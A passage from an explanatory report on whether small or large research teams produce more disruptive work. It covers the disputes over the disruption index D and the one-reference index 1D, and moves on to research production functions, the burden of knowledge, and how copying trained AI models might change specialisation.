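The second is where teams look for ideas. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* describes this as the apparent main driver of the difference in disruption. The study measured the age and popularity of references across papers, patents and software, and found that larger teams drew on newer and more popular work. It did not show that this made them less disruptive. The measures of popularity and disruption also overlap. A paper that builds on a famous result will have a larger N_R than one that builds on a forgotten result, because many people cite the famous result anyway. This pulls a positive D towards zero even if the two papers are equally original.

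Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, since ten people together should know at least as much old literature as any one of them. In the preprint, unusual combinations of sources became more common as teams grew to about eight authors, then less common. The novelty score for twenty authors was a third of that for solo authors. Perhaps one person who knows two distant subjects can combine them more easily than two specialists who must first persuade their colleagues.

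This leads to the third mechanism, pressure to agree. Evans told The Conversation that a large group has to find a common denominator, which tends to be "yesterday's hits". The preprint cites experiments in which people in larger groups produced fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned and more often rejected outside views. But neither version of the study includes observations of scientists making decisions, so it cannot show that anyone was talked out of a more disruptive project.

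Small teams might also start with ordinary plans and change them more easily. A large team may already have equipment on order and students halfway through their theses, which makes changing course harder than it is for two people. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that it is unclear whether small teams propose more disruptive ideas or are quicker to pursue unexpected results. To tell which, researchers would need to know each team's original plan, which published papers seldom include.

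### The value of developmental work

A paper with a low D can still be important. Wu and colleagues conclude that science needs both small and large teams, and recommend that science policy support a range of team sizes. They object to funding ever larger teams at the expense of small ones. Some experiments need a large team. One was LIGO's detection of gravitational waves, which won a Nobel Prize even though Evans described it as possibly the most conservative experiment in history, because it tested a hundred-year-old idea of Einstein's.

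Ketterle's sodium experiment is another example. Its condensate was more than a hundred times larger than the rubidium one and helped establish that physicists could study this state of matter in the laboratory. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, give Ketterle's paper a D of −0.55. They also report negative scores for 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers and write that development is no less important than disruption.

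Small and large teams may also depend on each other. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues follow 2,640 papers with up to three authors that researchers first neglected and later cited heavily. A growing share of those citations came from papers with more than three authors, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that large teams develop what small teams begin. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because the share of all papers with more than three authors rose from 9 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 2014.

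## Whether the small-team finding comes from the way disruption is measured

The average difference in D between small and large teams is so small that a minor bias in the formula could produce it. Critics think the length of reference lists creates such a bias. Large teams tend to cite more sources, and a longer list can lower D even when later researchers use the paper in the same way. The dispute began in 2023 and was still open in October 2026, when two preprints reached opposite conclusions.

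### What one more reference does to the score

In the earlier example, 6 later papers cited only the paper, 4 cited both the paper and its one reference, and 10 cited only the reference, so D was 0.1. Suppose its authors had also listed a second reference, which 2 of those 6 papers happen to cite, along with 10 new papers. The paper itself is the same, and the same 10 papers cite it. But N_F is now 4, N_B is 6 and N_R is 20, so

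D = (4 − 6) / (4 + 6 + 20) = −0.07.

The longer list added ten papers to N_R, which by itself would have reduced D to 0.07. It also moved two papers from N_F to N_B, which made D negative.

Huang and Xie propose the one-reference disruption index, or 1D, to avoid this. It applies the formula for D to one reference at a time, as if the paper had no others, and averages the results. For the first reference, the paper still scores 0.1. For the second, 8 papers cite the paper without the reference, 2 cite both and 10 cite only the reference, so the score is (8 − 2) / 20, or 0.3, and the paper's 1D is the average of the two scores, 0.2.

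The same extra reference therefore lowers D and raises 1D. The last row of the table adds a third reference that no later paper cites.

| References | N_F | N_B | N_R | D | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First and second | 4 | 6 | 20 | −0.07 | 0.2 |
| First, second and an obscure third | 4 | 6 | 20 | −0.07 | 0.47 |

Critics of D object that a paper can go from disruptive to developmental because its authors cited more thoroughly. Critics of 1D object that adding an obscure reference can more than double a paper's score, even though the paper's relation to its first reference has not changed. The obscure reference scores 1, the maximum, because none of the ten papers that cite the new paper also cite that reference.

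### Adjusting for references and citations

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, were mainly disputing a claim that science as a whole had become less disruptive over time, but their argument also applies to teams. They rewrite the index as

D = [(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)] ÷ [1 + N_R / (N_F + N_B)].

The first bracket always lies between −1 and 1, but the second has no upper limit. As reference lists lengthen, N_R grows and moves D towards zero. A longer list is also more likely to include a famous work, which alone can add hundreds of papers to N_R. In their data, the average list grew from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s.

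They then ran a regression on 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009 to separate the effects of references, citations and authors. Going from 5 references to 50 lowered D by about 0.06. Going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01, the opposite of the 2019 result.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) used a change at the journal *PNAS* as a cleaner test of how the length of the reference list affects disruption scores (D). From 2011, authors could choose a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The paper compared 18,644 articles across the two formats. Articles in the long format had 57 references on average, against 41 in the ordinary one, but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap. The estimated coefficient implies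 that doubling the references moves a score about 0.003 closer to zero, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Authors chose the format themselves, so the articles may have differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that long reference lists dilute D. The comparison doesn't test whether dilution explains the difference between small and large teams, because team sizes were about the same in both formats.

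For this analysis, they used 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and scored each against others from the same journal and year. They left out papers with fewer than ten references, partly because gaps in a database can produce false extremes. If a paper's references are missing, no later paper can fall into N_B or N_R, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. After they adjusted for references and citations, D rose slightly with team size from about three authors upwards. The difference between two authors and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider too small to matter for policy.

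The preprint of that article, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024), criticizes the 2019 study for leaving reference and citation counts out of its regressions. It also objects to comparisons between papers from different eras. Supporters of the index often contrast Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which had two authors, 6 references and a D of 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which had more than 200 authors, 452 references and a D of −0.017.

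Whether to adjust for the number of references depends on why large teams cite more. If each author adds a few favourite sources, including their own earlier papers, the extra references have little to do with the research, and adjusting for them is right. But if a team cites more because its project builds on more existing work, the long list is part of what makes the paper developmental, and adjusting for it hides a real difference. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Adjusting for citation counts is even more awkward, because D is itself calculated from the papers that cite the work.

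### Five years of citations or twenty

Petersen and colleagues counted only citations from a paper's first five years. In a 2025 reply, Lin and colleagues argued that this limit had produced Petersen's positive result. Researchers are slower to notice work by small teams, so a short window misses much of its influence. The 2019 study counted citations over the longest period available for each paper.

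They repeated the 2023 regression with the same selection rules and adjustments for references and citations. Like the 2023 study, they found that D rose with team size when they counted five years of citations. They then ran the regression on papers from six different years, counting citations until 2020, which gave windows of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 25 years. The relationship turned negative at about ten years and stayed negative in the longer windows. The more elaborate 2025 regression showed the same pattern.

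Papers from 1995 and 2015 differ in more than how long people have had to cite them. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues took 676,831 papers from 2005 and compared a five-year and a twenty-year version of D for the same papers. The results again went from positive to negative. (The other tests use citations only up to 2020, which would allow fifteen years for these papers, so the length of the longer window is unclear.)

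This is the strongest answer to the claim that list length explains everything, because the regression already adjusts for it. It also shows that the sign of the team-size effect is fragile. Two groups of researchers used the same equation and much the same data, but whether large teams looked slightly more or slightly less disruptive depended on how many years the researchers waited before measuring disruption.

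### Cutting reference lists to the same length

Huang and Xie tried to remove the effect of reference list length directly. In a method they call reference balancing, they randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until every team size had the same mix of short and long lists as solo papers. Their main test uses papers published before 1990, which can be followed for 30 years.

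In every citation window, from 2 years to 30 and with no limit, D fell with team size before the deletions and rose with it afterwards. On this evidence, the choice of window matters much less than Lin and colleagues had argued.

The procedure is probably unfair because it deletes references at random, whereas an author who lists only ten sources likely keeps the ones that matter most. If a team lists thirty and the procedure randomly keeps ten, it removes the team's most important source two times out of three. Later papers that cite the team's work together with that source can then move from N_B to N_F, which makes the team look more disruptive than it was. Only papers with several authors have references deleted. Huang and Xie warn that deleting references mechanically raises D, and they present the test as a diagnostic that does not identify a cause.

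The effect can be large. In the worked example, the paper with two references had a D of −0.07. Deleting one reference at random gives a D of 0.1 or 0.3, so the average is 0.2, twice the score of the paper that had only one reference to begin with.

That average is also the paper's 1D score. In general, 1D is the average D a paper would have if the analyst kept one of its references at random and deleted the rest. Reference balancing and 1D therefore depend on the same assumption, that all of a paper's references are equally good evidence of what it built on. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated tests would be.

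Large teams have not always cited more than solo authors. For papers from the 2010s, Huang and Xie report averages of 36 references for solo authors and 43 for teams of ten or more. For papers from the 1980s, the averages were 25 and 22, and teams of every size cited less than solo authors. Solo papers seem to include many with very short reference lists and some with very long ones. Since D falls most steeply with length among short lists, the surplus of short lists could still raise solo authors' average D, but comparing average lengths doesn't show that it does.

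### Prize-winning papers as a test of 1D

Measured by 1D, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It also rises in each of the four broad domains of science that Huang and Xie examine. The size of the increase is uncertain, because their supplement lists it as 0.019, about a third of the 0.06 difference between those averages. Individual papers' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the increase is either 0.4 or 0.13 standard deviations.

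To test whether 1D measures the right thing, Huang and Xie checked whether it gives high scores to papers that experts have recognized as breakthroughs. They used six collections: papers behind Nobel Prizes, the Turing Award in computing and the Lasker Awards in medicine; milestones chosen by the *Physical Review* journals; *Science* magazine's Breakthroughs of the Year; and computer science papers that won "test of time" awards.

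The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises each comparison. It is the chance that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. An AUC of 1 means every breakthrough outranks every ordinary paper, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Collection | Papers | AUC of D | AUC of 1D | AUC of number of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
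| Lasker Awards | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Test-of-time awards | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

1D is clearly much better at picking out celebrated papers, and the last column shows that it does more than count references. But experts also celebrate papers that develop existing work, and these should have a negative D. An AUC of 0.26 means that an ordinary paper has a higher D than a *Science* breakthrough about three times in four, well above the half expected by chance. D may be a poor measure of these breakthroughs, or most of them may develop existing work, in which case their low scores are correct.

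Huang and Xie also point out that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for ordinary papers from the same domains and decades. This comparison is evidence about important work, which may not be disruptive. A few giant collaborations may account for much of the difference, since one paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average for a group of fewer than 500 papers by more than two.

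### A developmental discovery with a high 1D

In a reply the same month, Lin and colleagues argued that 1D plainly fails for Wolfgang Ketterle's sodium experiment, which extended another group's work with rubidium. Its D is −0.55, but its 1D is +0.61, which would make it strongly disruptive.

The scores against individual references explain the difference. Ketterle's paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has over 5,000 citations, and −0.04 against the paper on a parallel experiment with lithium, which has over 2,000. But it scores +0.89 against a magnetic trap paper with about 350 citations and +0.96 against an optical trap paper with about 150. Since 1D counts all twelve references equally, the less-cited ones outweigh the rubidium paper.

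They also prove that references with few citations can't produce negative scores. Suppose N later papers cite the new paper, a papers cite both it and a given reference, and b papers cite only the reference. The score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b).

When a paper is scored against one of its references, the score is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite it also cite that reference. So if a paper has 1,000 citations, any reference with fewer than 500 must score above zero, however closely the paper builds on it.

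Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones. If a longer list mainly adds obscure works, it adds scores close to 1 and raises the average. In data on 9.4 million journal articles, Lin and colleagues found that 1D rose with the length of the reference list among papers with the same number of authors. Huang and Xie also report that 1D rises with list length over much of the range, though they suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of references. If large teams do cite more works, 1D could therefore rise with team size for reasons unrelated to disruption, which is the same kind of problem 1D was meant to solve.

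The proof alone doesn't show that 1D is wrong. If a paper becomes far better known than one of its sources, it is reasonable to say the paper has displaced that source. The disagreement is over whether displacing a minor technique should count as much as displacing the central idea.

Huang and Xie define a second version of 1D that gives more weight to references with more citations, but they report no results for it. This weighted version would answer much of the objection. In the worked example, adding the obscure third reference raises the weighted score only from 0.19 to 0.22, but raises the unweighted score from 0.2 to 0.47. For Ketterle's paper, a rough calculation from the four references above gives about +0.3 when they are weighted equally and −0.3 when they are weighted by citations. Nobody has yet reported whether the weighted version also rises with team size.

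The formula raises another difficulty for the tests on prize-winning papers. If a paper has 1,000 citations and each of its references has 100, every score must be at least 0.8, even if all the papers that cite those references also cite that paper. A heavily cited paper will therefore tend to have a high 1D. Prize-winning papers are usually heavily cited, so 1D may identify them largely by their citations. Huang and Xie compared 1D with the number of references but not the number of citations. Papers by larger teams also receive more citations on average, which could account for some of the rise in 1D with team size.

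Ketterle's paper is typical. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 have a positive 1D, so 1D barely detects important developmental work.

Lin and colleagues also tested how much of 1D's success comes from ignoring the difference between disruptive and developmental papers. Nobel-winning papers are unusually common at both ends of D. When they dropped the sign, so that −0.55 counted as 0.55, D's AUC for Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. Dropping the sign therefore accounts for more than half of 1D's advantage over D. These figures differ slightly from Huang and Xie's because Lin and colleagues compared the prize-winning papers with 50,000 random ones.

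### Why the two sides disagree about D

Huang and Xie find that D depends strongly on the number of references, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend. This may be partly because they describe the same curve differently. In Huang and Xie's data, average D falls steeply as the number of references grows, turns negative at about 11, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. The whole drop is about 0.0165 on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone looking for a steady trend across all reference counts might reasonably find none. The samples also differ, since Lin and colleagues use only journal articles published up to 2015.

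The two sides also disagree about what a longer reference list contains. If D mainly compares a paper with its most-cited reference, as Lin, Li and Wu argue, adding minor references changes D little, as with the obscure third reference in the example. But a list of forty references is more likely to include a very famous work than a list of ten, so D can fall as lists get longer even if the most-cited reference almost entirely determines it. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the paper built on the famous work or only mentioned it in passing, and D doesn't distinguish the two cases.

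Huang and Xie shuffled the citations between papers to test how much of the fall is mechanical. This kept the number of references and citations almost unchanged but removed any real pattern of disruption. D still fell by 0.0141, or about 85 percent of the original drop, which is strong evidence that longer reference lists push D towards zero. However, D never became negative in the shuffled data, because hardly any paper cited both a work and its references. The test therefore does not show whether the negative scores of real papers, which mark work as developmental, are mechanical.

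### Half of the 2019 claim, for papers only

The simplest way to control for the length of reference lists is to compare papers with the same number of references. Lin and colleagues did this for papers with 20, 30 and 40 references. At each length, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5 percent with the lowest D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. Longer reference lists therefore don't explain why large teams do more strongly developmental work by this measure.

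The 2019 study also claimed that small teams are more likely to write the most disruptive papers. Lin and colleagues don't report the corresponding test for the top 5 percent. Large teams might appear more often in both the top and bottom 5 percent because they get more citations. Papers with many citations are less likely to have scores near zero, since N_R makes up a smaller part of the total. Lin and colleagues' test also leaves out papers with fewer than 20 references, where D falls most steeply and the dispute about length matters most.

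When Huang and Xie plot average D against the number of references separately for each team size, the curves nearly coincide. Large teams could still write more of the extremely developmental papers while their average paper scores about the same as other teams'.

In a 2026 journal article, Leibel and Bornmann independently tested how far the result depends on the analyst's choices. They used a multiverse analysis, running every plausible combination of data, measures and statistical models instead of picking one. Small teams did score higher on D on average, but the size of the difference varied a great deal with the method. A summary of the wider literature from LMU Munich advises against basing policy on disruption scores until researchers have validated them better. Nobody has yet settled how much of the 2019 difference in rare, highly disruptive papers would remain among papers with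 equally long reference lists.

All these comparisons also leave out papers that nobody cites. According to Huang and Xie's supplement, this excludes 39 percent of solo papers but only 14.5 percent of papers with ten or more authors. Solo authors may do well among cited papers and still be less likely to write a paper that gets cited.

Neither of the 2026 preprints re-tests the 2019 findings on patents or software. A bias from reference lists in papers wouldn't refute those findings, but it wouldn't give any reason to trust them more.

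### Measures of novelty that don't use D

Measuring new ideas without using later citations is one way to avoid the dispute. In *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, Lin and Wu (2023) used a standard list of scientific concepts and looked for the first paper to mention each one in its title. Of 88 million papers published between 1800 and 2020, about one in 200 introduced a concept. Papers with two authors were the most likely to do this, and the chance fell steadily for larger teams. Lin and Wu also looked for the first use of each technology code among 6.6 million US patents. About one in 50 patents introduced a code, and the chance fell with each added inventor.

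These results don't depend on the length of reference lists, but they may partly reflect the year of publication. A term's first use is more likely to fall early in a dataset, when most terms have yet to appear, and early papers had fewer authors. Lin and Wu report no adjustment for the year, so small teams may look more original partly because they were more common in the early years. The overall correlations with team size are tiny, −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents. Looking for new terms in titles can also miss a new idea, if the team describes it in older terms or someone else names it later.

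Other measures are based on unusual combinations of existing ideas. Wu and colleagues examined how often papers cited pairs of journals, or used pairs of keywords, that rarely appear together in other papers. This kind of novelty rose with team size, but by less with each added member. Their other measure of unusual combinations was highest for medium-sized teams, unlike D and the test of new concepts.

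The length of a paper's reference list can also distort these measures. A list of 10 references contains 45 pairs and a list of 40 contains 780, so a longer list has many more chances to include an unusual pair, which would tend to favour large teams. Combining ideas from distant subjects is also different from introducing a new concept, and a team of eight may be better than a team of two at combining ideas but worse at introducing new concepts.

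## Penalties inside a team and diminishing returns across a whole field

Even if large teams are less original or less productive per person, science as a whole need not suffer, because a funder with more researchers can start new teams instead of enlarging old ones. Whether that works depends on the cause of the losses, and "diminishing returns to research" can refer to several. A team that grows from four people to twelve may lose output to meetings. A field that grows from ten teams to thirty may lose output because some teams make the same discovery, even if each still has four members. A field may also produce less each year with no change in the size or number of its teams, because its researchers have already found the easy results and have more to learn before they can find the hard ones.

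### Larger teams or more teams

Suppose that a team of n people produces f(n) results a year. A funder with N researchers can form N/n teams, which together produce

(N/n) × f(n).

This equals N times the output per person, f(n)/n, so the best team size is the one with the highest output per person. The table gives invented figures for a field in which a few specialists achieve much more together than alone, but larger teams lose time to coordination.

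| Team size (n) | Output per team, f(n) | Output per person | Output of 24 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 24 |

The team of twelve produces the most per project, but its members would produce twice as much in teams of four. If 48 researchers join a field that has six teams of four, tripling the number of teams triples output to 144, while tripling the size of each team raises it only to 72. Losses inside large teams, however steep, therefore don't limit a field that can keep adding small ones.

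Some problems can't be divided this way. If detecting gravitational waves takes a team of a thousand, 250 separate teams of four will detect none. Extra teams also have to wait if every experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Separate teams can also duplicate one another's work. Imagine a field with ten equally promising problems, where each team picks one at random and solves it within a year. With m teams, the average number of different problems solved is

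10 × (1 − 0.9^m).

Five teams solve 4.1 different problems on average, ten solve 6.5 and twenty solve 8.8. The first doubling multiplies the field's output by 1.59 and the second by only 1.35, even though team quality and size stay the same. Real researchers do better because they talk to one another and avoid crowded topics. A repeated discovery also has some value as a check on the first.

### The research production function

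To describe a whole field or economy, economists often use a research production function:

new knowledge per year = constant × L^λ × A^φ.

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing knowledge. The headcount exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which output rises when the number of researchers rises by one percent and knowledge stays the same. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1, 1.68 if λ is 0.75, and 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

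The other exponent, φ (phi), measures how existing knowledge affects the output of a given number of researchers. A positive φ means that, on balance, past discoveries make new ones easier. If φ is −1, the same researchers produce half as much when the stock of knowledge doubles.

The equation comes from a 1995 article by the economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how economists have applied the equation to computer hardware, farming and medicine, as well as to whole economies.

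The equation does not include team size because it assumes that researchers organise themselves in some steady way as their numbers change. If newcomers to a field always have to join existing laboratories rather than start their own, coordination losses will lower the field's λ. Better management could reverse those losses and raise λ again, but it could not reverse losses that come from a shortage of separate problems.

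### What the burden of knowledge does to growth

Benjamin Jones's model of specialisation leads to the same equation. Because of crowding, each researcher's rate of ideas is proportional to L^(−σ), so L researchers together have ideas at a rate proportional to

X^χ × L^(1−σ) × b^β,

where X is the productivity of the economy, b is each researcher's breadth of expertise and χ (chi) is the direct effect of existing technology on how easily people find ideas. Breadth is itself proportional to X^(1/ε − δ), where ε is the exponent for the cost of education and δ the exponent for the depth of knowledge. Putting this in place of b gives

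new ideas = constant × L^(1−σ) × X^(χ − β(δ − 1/ε)).

If X stands for the stock of knowledge, then

λ = 1 − σ and φ = χ − β(δ − 1/ε).

Duplication therefore lowers λ, and the burden of knowledge lowers φ, provided that δ is greater than 1/ε so that researchers become narrower. (The result for λ depends on a fixed number of specialties, so that doubling the researchers doubles the crowd in each. If newcomers could open new specialties, λ would be closer to 1.)

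Neither exponent includes coordination loss, because forming and running a team takes no resources in the model. In a more realistic version, much of that loss would probably belong in φ, even though it occurs inside teams. Adding researchers while knowledge stays the same produces more teams of the same size, because each researcher's breadth of expertise doesn't change. Teams get larger when deeper knowledge makes researchers specialize more narrowly, so the extra coordination would come with the growth of A.

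The two exponents also determine how fast the economy can grow in the long run. For knowledge to grow at a steady percentage rate, the amount of new knowledge must rise as fast as the stock, which requires

growth rate of knowledge = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ (1 − φ).

As in the earlier example, ε is 2 and σ is 0.5. Here χ is 0, and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. If δ is 0.5, breadth stays constant, φ is 0 and productivity grows by 2 percent a year. If δ and β are both 1, φ falls to −0.5 and productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year. If δ is 1 but β is only 0.1, productivity grows by 1.9 percent a year, although teams grow just as much with each doubling of productivity as they do when β is 1.

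In this equation the growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising, not on how many there are. Jones proposes this as the reason productivity growth did not speed up in the twentieth century, even though the number of people in research and development rose enormously. The number of patents per research worker also fell, both across countries and within American manufacturing industries. If the number of researchers stopped rising, the growth rate would gradually fall towards zero, unless φ were high enough for knowledge to sustain its own growth.

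"Fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first, would have the same effect by making χ negative. Growth depends only on the total, φ, so national growth figures can't show how much of a low φ comes from fishing out and how much from narrower expertise. Jones allows that the burden of knowledge may be what economists had been calling fishing out, or may slow growth further on top of it. In a version of the model that counts years of study, longer education also slows growth by leaving a smaller share of each career for research.

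### Estimates of the headcount exponent

The best-known evidence on falling research productivity concerns computer chips. Chip density doubled at a roughly regular pace for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and research productivity falling in other products, industries and firms.

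The figure alone does not determine λ. If λ is 1, the 18-fold larger workforce does 18 times as much research, and further progress has become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.75, the workforce does only 8.7 times as much, because some of its members get in one another's way, and progress has become 8.7 times as hard. If λ were 0.2, progress would have become only 1.8 times as hard, and most of the extra effort would have been wasted.

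The same ambiguity affects estimates for whole economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate for 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year. That estimate assumes λ is 1 and implies a φ of −2.1. The paper's own projections use a φ of −1.4 and a λ of 0.75, an assumption taken from Bloom and colleagues. In its equation for the growth rate of knowledge, the exponent on A is φ − 1. The table shows what each pair of exponents implies, along with a third pair calculated to match the same growth with a λ of 0.2.

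| λ | φ | Implied yearly growth of productivity | Output if researchers double today | Output if researchers increase tenfold today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 1.4% | × 2 | × 10 |
| 0.75 | −1.4 | 1.3% | × 1.68 | × 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.4% | × 1.15 | × 1.6 |

All three pairs fit the historical growth rate about equally well, but they imply very different effects from a sudden increase in researchers. From steady growth, economists can estimate only the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ). Erdil and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort, and it also matters in debates about whether automated research could make growth explosive. To estimate λ alone, economists need a change in the number of researchers that has a cause unrelated to the state of knowledge and happens before much new knowledge accumulates.

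The low value in the last row is plausible. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of how much more knowledge comes from additional research resources and found an average exponent of about 0.2. Economists call the losses that occur when more people do research at once "stepping on toes". An earlier review by Sequeira and Neves found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

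The average of 0.2 is a poor guide to what another thousand researchers would add. It combines studies that measured resources in different ways, and those that used labour tended to produce higher values, as did those that included international links. Studies of rich countries alone tended to produce lower ones. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be typical of all those economists have made.

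### Why λ is so hard to measure

An economist first has to decide whose work to count. To explain progress in chess programs, she could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually rises much faster because it starts near zero, so the two counts give different values of λ for the same progress. Computing power for experiments may also explain much of the improvement, and neither count includes it. Bloom and colleagues had to abandon several cases for similar reasons. They had a good historical series for the price of light, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower it, and they couldn't determine which researchers to count.

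Measuring research effort by spending instead of headcount causes another problem. If governments double their research budgets, some of the increase may go to higher salaries for the same scientists. Dividing spending by researchers' wages corrects for part of this, but people who join an expanding field may also be less productive than those already in it. An estimate of λ would then be below 1 even if nobody duplicated anyone's work. Duplication and weaker recruits need different remedies, but both lower the estimate, so it doesn't show which is responsible.

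Output is just as hard to measure. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. Economists cannot observe it directly, and their estimates depend on how they measure education, capital and even GDP. Patents are easier to count, but a change in patent law can raise or lower their number even when research has not changed. An economist who measures research effort by patents may then find that more effort makes little difference, and so estimate a λ that is much too low.

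Erdil and colleagues suggest that a measure of research effort should at least explain the data better than a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. They report that measures often fail this test. Researchers clearly do contribute to progress, so the more likely explanation is that the data series are too short, too noisy or poorly matched to the progress they are supposed to explain.

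Research by AI systems raises the problem of counting in a new form. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests measuring AI labour as

C^γ × K,

where C is how capable the models are, K is the quantity of AI researchers (measured by the computing power spent on running them), and γ (gamma) is the return to greater capability. Twice as many equally capable AI researchers count as twice as much labour, so any duplication among them has to enter the calculation elsewhere. The paper describes the link between capability and research effort as the hardest of its three terms to measure, partly because there are almost no data on what AI laboratories spend on running models. A value of λ from human research would be of limited use here even if economists agreed on one, since they would still not know what to enter for L.

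### Why studies of team size do not estimate λ

Comparing a five-author paper with a two-author paper provides evidence about f(5) and f(2), but not about what would happen if the field had twice as many teams of either size. In the example with ten problems, every team solves one problem a year whether the field has five teams or twenty, so a study of individual teams would not detect that half the work is duplicated when there are twenty.

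The usual correction for citations hides such losses completely, because it makes the average score 1 in every field, regardless of the field's size. This is sensible when comparing teams within a field, but it removes the difference between large and small fields needed to estimate λ.

The fall in fractional output per author between 2000 and 2020 does not give an estimate of λ either, because the number of researchers, team size and the stock of knowledge all rose over the same period.

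The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States comes closer to what is needed, because it suddenly added researchers to some fields and not others. The Americans' productivity fell, as one would expect from crowding. But the newcomers brought unfamiliar results, so L and A rose together. They also competed for limited university posts and journal pages. Some of the papers the Americans didn't publish may therefore have been results the newcomers had already proved, while others may have been mathematics that nobody got the chance to do.

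## Whether AI workers would carry a burden of knowledge

The burden of knowledge exists because people learn slowly, forget and die, so each generation has to learn everything again. AI models don't obviously share these limits. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow, each with everything the original learned. If one AI worker can know a whole field, AI workers wouldn't need to form teams to pool knowledge, though they might still divide a big job to finish it sooner.

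### Learning once and copying the result

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines robots, which he calls ems, that run on simulations of scanned human brains. Training one em to do a job and copying it a million times would produce a million trained workers. A critic writing on Econlib (2016) observes that Hanson often argues by analogy that ems will usually do what people do because they are copies of people. By that logic, an em chemist would be about as specialized as the chemist whose brain was scanned. Copying would spare the new ems from studying chemistry, but it wouldn't by itself broaden their knowledge.

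AI workers could have broader knowledge if a firm spent more on training the model they are copied from. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay about firms whose workers and managers are all descendants of today's language models. Such a firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, so it could afford to give them the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field. Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms would work.

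Jones's model has no copying, but it is easy to add. A researcher in the model keeps broadening until β times her income from ideas equals ε times the cost of her education. A developer who trains one model for N copies collects N incomes and pays for one education, so the condition becomes

β × N × income per copy = ε × cost of training.

Income per copy rises with breadth b as b^β, and the cost of training rises as b^ε. The best breadth is therefore proportional to N^(1/(ε − β)), where N is the number of copies, until the model covers the whole circle of knowledge. The table starts from the last stage of the earlier example, in which knowledge had a depth of 4, each person covered 20 percent of the circle and a project needed five people. It keeps β at 1 and ε at 2, and assumes that extra copies don't make one another's ideas less valuable.

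| Copies | Share of the circle worth training for | Cost of training | Cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 16 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100% | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 16 | 0.016 |

Training for the whole circle already pays at five copies, the size of the human team. In general, the developer needs about

(human team size)^(ε − β)

copies. That is about 21 if β is only 0.1, and 125 if β is 1 but the cost of training rises with the fourth power of the amount learned. The true exponents for AI models could be quite different, but a widely used model runs in far more copies than either number.

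Training a model on deeper knowledge would still cost more, but the developer would pay that cost once per model. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, calls the training of large language models "extraordinarily expensive" and notes that a few giant companies are paying for it. The burden of knowledge might therefore limit how many companies can train a broad model but have little effect on how many copies of that model must work together on a project.

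### How much one model covers

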